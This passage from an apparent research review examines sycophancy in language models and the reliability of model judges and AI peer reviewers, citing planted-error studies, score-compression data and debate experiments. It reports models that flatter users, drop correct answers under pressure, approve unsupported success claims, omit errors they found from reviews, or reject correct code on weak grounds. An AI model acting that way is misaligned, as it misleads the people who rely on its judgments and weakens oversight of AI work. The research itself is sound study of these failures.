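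- New probability of agreement: 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.989) = 52%

With β = 4 the probability would be 83%, so hard training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one in the model. The result also depends on how often the model originally agreed. A model that started at only 2% would reach 3% with β = 1 and 13% with β = 4.

Comparing average rewards can be misleading when training is strong, because e^(βr) gives heavy weight to unusually high rewards. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.5 and the tenth, which is especially charming, gets 4.0. Agreement has the lower average, 0.85, and very weak training would make it slightly less common. But with β = 1, its share would rise from 40% to 63%, almost entirely because of the charming answers.

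Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correcting answers scored higher for the rest. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the mix of prompts and how strongly the developer optimises for the reward.

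Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices directly, grading the answers in three collections of comparisons for how much each agreed with the user. The choices in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers playing the user, those in Chatbot Arena from real users, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
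|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. In all three collections, people favoured agreement with valid factual claims. For invalid claims about morality and relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that people's choices don't broadly reward flattery, though they do in some groups of comparisons.

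This weakens the preference-training account but does not refute it. The researchers did not train a model on these comparisons, and the arithmetic above shows how intensive training can enlarge a small advantage. A model rewarded in many cases where agreement was deserved might also learn that agreement in general earns rewards.

Some developers now use a language model instead of people to score answers during training, which could introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubrics emphasised the values and 36.9%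 when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, whereas 20 values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that training with a judge's rubric can accidentally make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

### Sycophancy before preference training

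If preference training were the main cause, models would be much less sycophantic before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. Pretraining produces the base model, which then goes through instruction tuning and preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have a further stage that rewards answers a program can check.

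The researchers used three existing tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user disputes it. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user expressed, with 50% as the neutral score. ELEPHANT measures softer behaviour in personal advice, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their account of a quarrel.

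| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
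| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the instruction-tuned model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Preference training therefore wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these models.

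The table doesn't point to instruction tuning as the sole source either. On ELEPHANT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and instruction-tuned models, but on SycEval the base models had the highest scores. OLMo 3's largest increase on the Perez test, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, after preference training. The 92% figure, from Tülu 3 on the Perez test, can make a real effect look small. Preference training there cut the share of answers that did not side with the user by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

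Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a cause. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, confirmed that strengthening it could make the models more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. In two of the three models, the average instruction-tuning example produced the pattern about as strongly as the average preference example. Instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly all came from that stage. But in the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so preference training did favour agreement to some extent.

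Preference training may also have had an indirect effect. Stronger models that had already had preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples. A small model that imitates them could pick up their sycophancy before seeing any preference comparisons of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out. The models they tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading companies don't release the intermediate copies from training that researchers would need to test their models in a similar way.

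Part of the dispute arises because "sycophancy" covers different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two of them in 13 models from five families, including base models and their further-trained versions. One is deferring to a claim that appears alongside a question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is backing down from an answer when the user objects.

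Researchers have measured deference on multiple-choice questions by reading the probability the model gave to each option. The model's lead is the natural logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the option someone suggests. The push is how much the suggestion shrinks that lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%. Its lead is ln(80/10) = 2.08, so a push of 1.5 won't change its answer. A model that starts at 45% and 30% has a lead of only 0.41, so the same push will change its answer. A model that changes its answer less often may therefore be just as susceptible to suggestion but more confident at the start.

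Base models already showed deference. A professor's suggestion swayed them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong, and the models trained from them nearly always ranked sources in the same order. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons across models and datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. Merely noting that an option was on the list, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

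When the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept it, while their trained descendants often dropped it, even in some cases where they had held it firmly. If the user named another option, the trained models switched to it 61 to 100% of the time, whereas the same suggestion succeeded 12 to 52% of the time when it came before the question. Instruction tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 the behaviour increased at each training stage.

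Both studies found that much sycophancy appears before preference training, but their results for base models conflict. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave up correct answers under pressure, while Yao and colleagues found that they seldom did. This may be because Yang's team used free-form answers, increasingly elaborate counterarguments and a language model as grader, whereas Yao's team used a bare objection and read the answer directly from the model's probabilities. Base models also produce more garbled text in conversation, and Yao's team had to exclude one base model that stopped answering with a letter. It is still uncertain how base models respond when someone argues with them.

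### Leniency when the author is absent

Although the checking of maths solutions involved no author, none of the sycophancy tests measured how leniently a model grades an absent author's work, so applying their results to model judges takes some inference. Giving way in conversation is the least relevant behaviour, since a judge that reads a paper once faces no objections. Deference to claims is a more plausible cause of leniency because work is full of claims. A proof includes the claim that each step follows, and a computer-use agent writes that it has finished its task. The judges that Sun and colleagues tested often accepted such claims from agents when the screenshots didn't support them. If base models already lean toward whatever is claimed in their prompt, a judge could be lenient to an absent author without having learned to please anyone.

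This kind of deference is often sensible, and the same judges became less accurate without the agents' accounts. But a judge has to give less weight only to claims that are wrong, and to do that it must detect the fault.

A model may approve faulty work because it can't detect the fault. Shapira and colleagues exclude such failures from their definition of sycophancy, which requires the user to have signalled a false belief. A model that can't detect the gap in a proof will approve it whether or not the author is present. Qwen3-VL-235B may have had this problem on the hardest agent runs, where it approved both successes and failures.

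But weak detection can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine whether a judge errs toward approval or rejection. The typical judge of student feedback caught 25% of the invalid comments. With a neutral threshold, it would have caught about 70%, so something else must have shifted its threshold toward approval.

That something need not be sycophancy. Only 7.5% of those comments were invalid, which favours a lenient threshold. For a judge with a d′ of 1.08, the threshold that minimises total errors is

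ln(0.925 / 0.075) / 1.08 ≈ 2.3

The typical judge's threshold was 1.21, which is less lenient than accuracy alone would have justified. Nobody had told the judges how rare invalid comments were, but a model trained on mostly sound explanations might treat new ones as probably sound. That wouldn't justify leniency in the judges of computer-use agents, since more than half of those runs had failed.

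Some models judge too strictly, which is also a problem for any general theory of flattery. Ministral reported errors in 69% of correct maths solutions, and the models that reviewed circuit designs wrongly rejected far more than they wrongly approved. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found hardly any excessive praise on chemistry or economics questions, and found it mostly where standards are a matter of interpretation. But models that judged student code were lenient, so a clear standard doesn't always prevent leniency.

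Sycophancy could also make a model strict, because it is a tendency to please the person asking, who in a review may not be the author. An editor who asks for errors may get invented ones, for the same reason that an author who hopes for praise gets too much of it. If so, telling a model to be critical might change whom the review pleases without making the model better at finding faults.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one judge a fixed mixture of good and bad work and changing only who appears to be asking. If sycophancy causes the leniency, the judge's threshold for reporting a fault should rise when the author asks and fall when an editor does, with d′ roughly constant. If the judge can't detect the faults, its verdicts should stay much the same whoever asks. The "What do you think?" experiment comes closest to this test, but it measured praise instead of verdicts,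 and the author was present in both conditions.

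## Planted errors in conference papers

Researchers test model judges by planting errors in scientific papers and checking whether the models' reviews report them. In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), GPT-4 found the error in 7 of 13 short papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used full-length papers and also compared the models' scores with those of human reviewers.

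The 165 papers came from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference that publishes its reviews. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models that anyone can download, reviewed the papers. Both had finished training before authors submitted the papers, so neither could have memorised them or their reviews.

### 145 errors in 55 papers

Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Nearly all contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find them without outside knowledge.

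| Type of error | Original | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The method is 2.25 times faster | It is 2.5 times faster, though the results still give 2.25 |
| Invalid statistical claim | The method is significantly better | It is significantly better (p = 0.08), which misses the usual 0.05 cutoff |
| Exaggerated claim | The method performs about as well as earlier ones | It consistently beats them all |
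| Reversed statement | Training and test data do not overlap | Training and testing use the same data |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy improves with depth | Accuracy gets worse with depth |
| Contradicted figure | A figure shows the loss falling steadily | The text describes it as rising after a certain point |
| Contradicted figure and text | Accuracy rises with model size in a figure and a table | The text describes the figure as showing a fall |
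| Contradicted figure only | A plotted distribution is symmetric | The text calls it strongly skewed, and only the image shows otherwise |

An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Pixtral-Large did the grading. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them.

The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Detection rose to 22.2% with a second prompt that instructed them to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that each figure or table showed what the text described.

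| Model | Input | Ordinary prompt | Cross-checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | Text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large | Text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Some types of error were much easier to find than others. With the ordinary prompt and text alone, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the changed numbers, while Qwen found 28% and 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends. The statistical errors may have been easiest because the contradiction is within one sentence, whereas catching a changed number requires comparing two distant passages.

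Under the ordinary prompt, giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors. Neither model reliably checked claims against images. The images may have taken attention away from the text, but Alharbi did not test the cause.

### Why the instruction helps, and why most errors escape

A model can write a plausible review without checking anything. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had never received. Published reviews usually discuss novelty, missing comparisons and clarity, and a model can imitate them without checking the abstract against the tables. Asking for this check in the prompt makes it part of the task.

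To catch a planted inconsistency in a paper that may contain hundreds of numbers, a model must find the two that disagree, recognise the conflict and report it. Models can fail even at reporting. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a review system recorded some planted errors in its working log but left them out of the final review.

A newer experiment shows more directly how instructions change what a model does. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with detailed instructions for checking a paper. On astrophysics papers, the agent given the short prompt read the paper and replied. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations, and its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

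The same agent could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found only 26.7% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, a review system built by the same researchers, always retrieves the cited papers, and it found 46.7%. Part of its lead may come from combining models from three companies, but a check is more dependable when software forces the model to make it than when the model can skip it.

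Alharbi did not establish a false-alarm rate, so the cross-checking prompt may have helped the models tell errors from correct text, or it may only have made them more likely to report errors. Both models were also much less capable than frontier models. Pixtral proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and graded the reviews.

Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms by having the models review unaltered copies of the papers, then checking the criticisms with other models and software. On machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 63.9% to 81.1%, while its clearly false criticisms fell from 12 to 9. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have become better at finding errors, not just more critical. On astrophysics papers, however, the false share of Claude Opus 4.7's criticisms rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. These prompts specified what to check, and a general instruction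 to be harsh may produce more false alarms.

### What stronger models find

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The table shows the share of errors each model found without tools.

| Model | Astrophysics: one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics: detailed prompt | Machine learning: one-sentence prompt | Machine learning: detailed prompt |
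|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The best of these results are far above Alharbi's, but the planted errors were different, so it is hard to measure exactly how much the models have improved. The choice of model mattered about as much as the prompt. Gemini with the one-sentence prompt did no better than Alharbi's much older models.

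GPT-5.5 scored in a similar range on two other tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them when it reviewed each paper in one pass, and 71.6% in a system that worked through the paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It was best at finding flaws in experimental design (85.2%) and worst at finding small changes to equations and numbers (47.3%). Some of the misses may have been correct, because the researchers audited 40 of the planted errors and judged seven to be ambiguous or not errors.

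In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71, and the worst found 30. The models had caught nearly all of an easier first set, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting information. The 71% detection rate therefore depends as much on the choice of errors as on the model.

Litvak planted seven errors that no system found, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the research plan) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the favourable ones. Cross-checking the paper's statements is little use here because the omissions don't create a contradiction, so the reviewer has to know what should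 have been there.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in AI conference papers and tested a review system based on Claude Sonnet 4. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, and fewer of those in minor details, counting any that it caught in at least one of four reviews. But in papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a known error, it identified that error only 16% of the time, or 26% if a similar complaint counted.

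The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system, which was designed for AI papers, because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notices were also vague, which made a match harder to establish. Even so, the tests on circuit designs also showed a large gap between planted and real errors, which suggests that planted-error tests overstate how many real mistakes a model will catch.

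Human reviewers do badly on such tests too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which several hundred reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read papers with nine major planted errors and found about three on average. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified a planted flaw. The humans and models read different papers with different errors, so these results don't show which are better at finding errors.

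### Scores that barely separate good papers from bad

Alharbi also compared the scores that the models and human reviewers gave to unaltered papers. The humans averaged 3.4 out of 10 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. Both models, given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

These scores are both inflated and compressed. Inflation alone would do little harm, since an editor could subtract two points from every score without changing the order of the papers. Compression is harder to correct. The best and worst groups differed by at most 0.2 points, so small accidental differences could easily change the order. Supplying the figures, for instance, raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Stretching the scale wouldn't help, because it would enlarge the accidental differences along with the real ones.

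Scores and detection rates showed no detectable difference whether Alharbi hid the authors' names, gave them prestigious affiliations or invented obscure ones. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, reading each paper and its reviews before deciding whether to accept it. Qwen's decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as accepting every paper with an average model score of at least 6.

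How well scores rank papers depends on the size of the gap between good and bad papers relative to the spread of scores within each group. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) reports the gap and the spread for 50 ICLR papers, in the versions that human reviewers had seen. The last column below divides the gap by the typical spread, which gives a rough equivalent of d′.

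| Reviewer | Mean for accepted papers | Mean for rejected papers | Gap | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

GPT-5's scores were inflated but still informative, and their correlation with the human averages was 0.62. The scores from Qwen and Llama were close to useless for choosing between papers. This table unfairly favors the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

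The wording of the reviews varied more than the scores. Fichtl and colleagues searched for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution", and found them in 47 of 50 Llama reviews, 21 of 50 Qwen reviews, 16 of 50 GPT-5 reviews and 44 of 192 human reviews (23%). Llama used such phrases more than twice as often as Qwen, though their average scores were nearly identical, so a restrained tone doesn't guarantee a realistic score.

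The models also tended to present faults as possible improvements. They proposed an action for 97 to 100% of the weaknesses they listed, compared with 69% for human reviewers. The prompt asked for actionable criticism, which probably explains some of the difference.

An earlier study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found that score inflation was concentrated among weak papers. GPT-5-mini gave 1,441 papers from two AI conferences an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. Among the ICLR papers, it scored those with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points above that average, but scored those with a human average of 7.5 slightly below it. Compression alone would produce this pattern, because a judge that gives almost every paper a 6 or an 8 will overrate the worst papers most.

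GPT-5-mini gave 479 of the 500 rejected papers a score of at least 5, which Zhu and colleagues estimated was roughly the minimum for acceptance at ICLR. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because a conference may reject a paper that scores above the minimum.

Telling GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee lowered its scores but didn't spread them out. The share of papers that received an 8 fell from 50% to 7%, while the share that received a 6 rose from 32% to 73%. With nearly three-quarters of the papers on the same score, an editor would find the scores even less useful for choosing between papers.

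Not every model inflates its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most models scored papers higher than humans did, but GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models on 300 ICLR papers. Gemini was generally generous. The OpenAI and Claude models scored close to humans on rejected and ordinary accepted papers but were harsher on the best ones, which narrowed the gap between the best papers and the rest.

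Score compression can also make a model look better than it is. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how close each reviewer's scores came to the average of the other human reviewers' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.88 and a typical human reviewer 0.84. But a judge that gave every paper a middling score could do well on this measure, because it would never be far from the average. A better test is whether the model scores an accepted paper above a rejected one. Claude did so 71% of the time, where chance is 50%.

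Counting a model's criticisms may work better than asking it for a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared highly regarded papers with poorly regarded ones, as judged by citations, awards and human scores. In the passage-by-passage system, GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on the weaker papers and 16 on the stronger ones. The weaker paper in a pair drew more comments 83% of the time. The papers in each pair came from opposite ends of the range, so they were easier to tell apart than most papers an editor has to choose between. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have learned during training which ones had become famous.

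## Judges instructed to find fault

People who want a tougher judge usually ask for a harsh tone, ask for specific evidence, or assign separate models to argue for and against the work. The kind of criticism they ask for seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be the most critical reviewer on a committee, its scores fell but did not separate good papers from bad. But telling models to cross-check a paper's numbers helped them find planted errors.

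| Approach | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Harsh tone | "You are an extremely strict reviewer. Be very critical and give no benefit of the doubt." |
| Specific evidence | "For each fault, quote the passage and give a calculation or example that proves it wrong. Then give your verdict." |
| Separate roles | To one model: "Make the best case for accepting this." To another: "Make the best case for rejecting it." To a third: "Check both cases against the work and decide." |

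For each approach, what matters is whether it raises d′ or only lowers the threshold.

### A harsh tone

Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a small test at the University of Idaho of how the tone of a grading prompt affects scores. Four models had classified texts as positive, neutral or negative and explained their choices. Another copy of one of them, gpt-oss-120b, graded the explanations for a sample of 400 texts on nine qualities, such as coherence and factuality, each on a five-point scale. Overton then added three lines to the grading prompt, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", and repeated the grading. The table averages the published scores over the nine qualities.

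| Model graded | Performance at classifying the texts | Ordinary prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | Best of the four | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Phi 4 | Fairly high | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 | Weak | 4.52 | 4.34 |

The harsh prompt lowered the scores and spread them out more, which Overton counts as an improvement. But a wider spread helps only if the lower scores go to worse work, and the test had no correct grades to compare them with. The score gap between the best and weakest classifiers grew only from 0.02 to 0.04 points. One strong classifier, gpt-oss-120b, fell to last place, mainly because its coherence score dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. Classification performance is only a rough check, since a good classifier may still write poor explanations, but it gives little sign that the harsh prompt made the scores better at distinguishing good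 work from bad. The ordinary prompt also asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the test compared a strict prompt with a stricter one.

### Asking for reasons and repairs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether asking a judge to support its objections makes it more careful. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict, an explanation of any fault and a corrected program.

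The fullest prompt, which asked for an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict, made most of the models reject more correct programs. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct programs with this prompt, compared with 43 when asked only for a verdict, and caught four more bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed less. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

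| Test set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs approved | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% | 2.6 | −0.67 |
| HumanEval | Verdict, reason and repair | 36.0% | 0.6% | 2.9 | −1.07 |
| MBPP | Verdict only | 58.5% | 6.6% | 1.3 | −0.86 |
| MBPP | Verdict, reason and repair | 62.3% | 5.4% | 1.3 | −0.96 |
| QuixBugs | Verdict only | 40.0% | 5.0% | 1.9 | −0.70 |
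| QuixBugs | Verdict, reason and repair | 50.0% | 2.5% | 2.0 | −0.98 |

The threshold fell on all three sets, but d′ barely changed on two of them, and its rise on the third, HumanEval, depends on only three buggy programs. The models' explanations for their false rejections were often weak. Of 4,190 explanations, 48% claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of it failing, and 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

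Some of these rejections were probably right, since Farrag found faulty labels in the test sets. In Farrag's repeat with newer models and corrected labels, the fullest prompt raised false rejections by about two percentage points and left d′ almost unchanged, at 4.0. The increase may be smaller for stronger models. Before the final label corrections, the fuller prompt raised false rejections by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

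When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed repair passed the task's tests 93% of the time. Farrag estimates that in a batch of 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the fuller prompt would add two false alarms but also supply about nine working repairs.

To check objections automatically, Jin and Chen proposed running the original program and the repaired one on the same inputs, and overturning the rejection if the two behave identically or if the repair fails where the original works. In Farrag's experiment, this reversed 62 of 195 apparent false rejections, while the share of buggy programs approved rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

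A weakness of Jin and Chen's prompts was that the model had to answer yes or no before explaining. A language model writes its reply in order, so reasoning that comes after a verdict can't change it. Mahmud saw the consequence in reviews of circuit designs, where Gemma 4 approved one design and then explained that the design computed the opposite of what the specification required.

Mahmud tested two changes, separately and together, on three models that normally gave short answers. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the circuit step by step, but still give the verdict first, tripled the length of their replies and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. The changes had little effect on models that already reasoned at length.

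Better reasoning may not explain all of this gain. GPT-4.1 had been rejecting 59% of correct designs and missing only 2% of bugs, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. A neutral threshold would have given it an accuracy of about 83% with the same d′. Most of its improvement could therefore have come from moving a badly placed threshold, this time toward approval.

### An examiner, an advocate and a challenger

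A single judge has to gather facts, weigh them and decide how serious each fault is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes giving these tasks to separate roles. The idea came from judges that identified a feature of some code but misjudged its importance. One judge praised a program's error handling as "defensive" when the program was silently discarding every error. Another gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that leaked memory and would eventually crash under sustained load, while a human expert gave it 1.

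The design has four steps:

1. An examiner lists facts about the code, such as which resources it releases, where it discards errors and what its tests cover. The examiner may not score the code or comment on its quality.
2. An advocate argues for the highest score that the examiner's record supports, citing entries in it.
3. A challenger argues the opposite case. If it establishes certain faults, fixed caps apply. A critical resource leak or an unhandled failure limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5. Raw global state, or putting the whole program in one file, limits maintainability to 2. If any quality scores 3 or less, the overall score cannot exceed it.
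4. An adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the record, dismisses speculative ones, and writes its reasons before giving the scores.

For the service that leaked memory, the examiner would record that the code never released the memory. The advocate could still praise the code's conventional naming, but once the adjudicator confirmed the leak, neither the robustness score nor the overall score could exceed 2.

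Wahi has not run the four roles together and makes no claim about how well they would work. Wahi tested some of their elements on a single judge, over six rounds of changes to its instructions. The table compares the judge's scores with reference scores for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
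| 3 | Cap for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap for event subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before scores | 28 | 0.57 |

Neither the stricter definitions nor the caps increased the number of exact matches. Putting the reasons first did, which fits Mahmud's result, but the gain over the original instructions was three directories in a single run. Human engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their scores had scored the other 39.

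The proposed caps might work better than the tested ones because the judge could no longer ignore them after finding a fault. However, they would not help it find faults, and they would make false alarms more damaging. If the challenger and the adjudicator both reported a leak that didn't exist, a good program's score could drop from 4 to 2.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested a simpler arrangement of opposed roles. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree and then argued for its own view. A weaker model read the exchange and judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also read the first model's argument without a critic.

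The table shows how often critics made each kind of mistake, as calculated from the published counts, and how much they improved the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones.

| Debating model → judge | Task | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Correct answers the critic opposed | Judge's gain from the critic |
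|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 22% | 1% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |

Critics were much more likely to endorse a wrong answer than to invent an objection to a correct one. Invented objections were more common for code, where critics often worked through the program incorrectly and reported a bug that wasn't there. Their false accounts of what the program does are easy to believe unless someone runs it.

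Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, and not only by making them stricter. With a critic, Qwen3.5-35B's wrong approvals fell from 16.0% of all answers to 8.7%, while its wrong rejections stayed at about 3.5%. If the share of wrong answers was the same with and without the critic, its d′ rose from roughly 1.4 to 2.1. The gain depended on the wording of the judge prompt, and with a simpler prompt it was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

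Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct and wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's arguments. As a critic, Claude Opus 4.6 met the first condition even though it endorsed half of the wrong answers, because the judge, Opus 4.5, did worse on its own. Neither condition held for the two judges that gained nothing. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself 67 to 82% of the time. With a critic, it did so only 16 to 31% of the time, and otherwise tended to repeat the debaters' claims. Claude Opus produced these percentages by reading the transcripts, and no person checked its work, but the drop is large.

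Further argument added almost nothing. For the three judges that benefited, verdicts based on the critic's opening statement matched those based on the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique would therefore have worked about as well with less computation. The critics were also free to agree with the answer, so the study supports getting a second opinion more than it supports Wahi's plan to make one role argue against the work. The study covered only five pairs of models, so the conditions for success are still just a plausible hypothesis.

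### Strictness that nobody asked for

A judge given the same instructions can become stricter when only the presentation of the work changes. AI systems often submit an answer with a record of the steps they supposedly took. People commonly worry that a long, careful-sounding record will persuade a model judge to approve bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both this idea and the opposite one, that a longer record gives the judge more claims to doubt.

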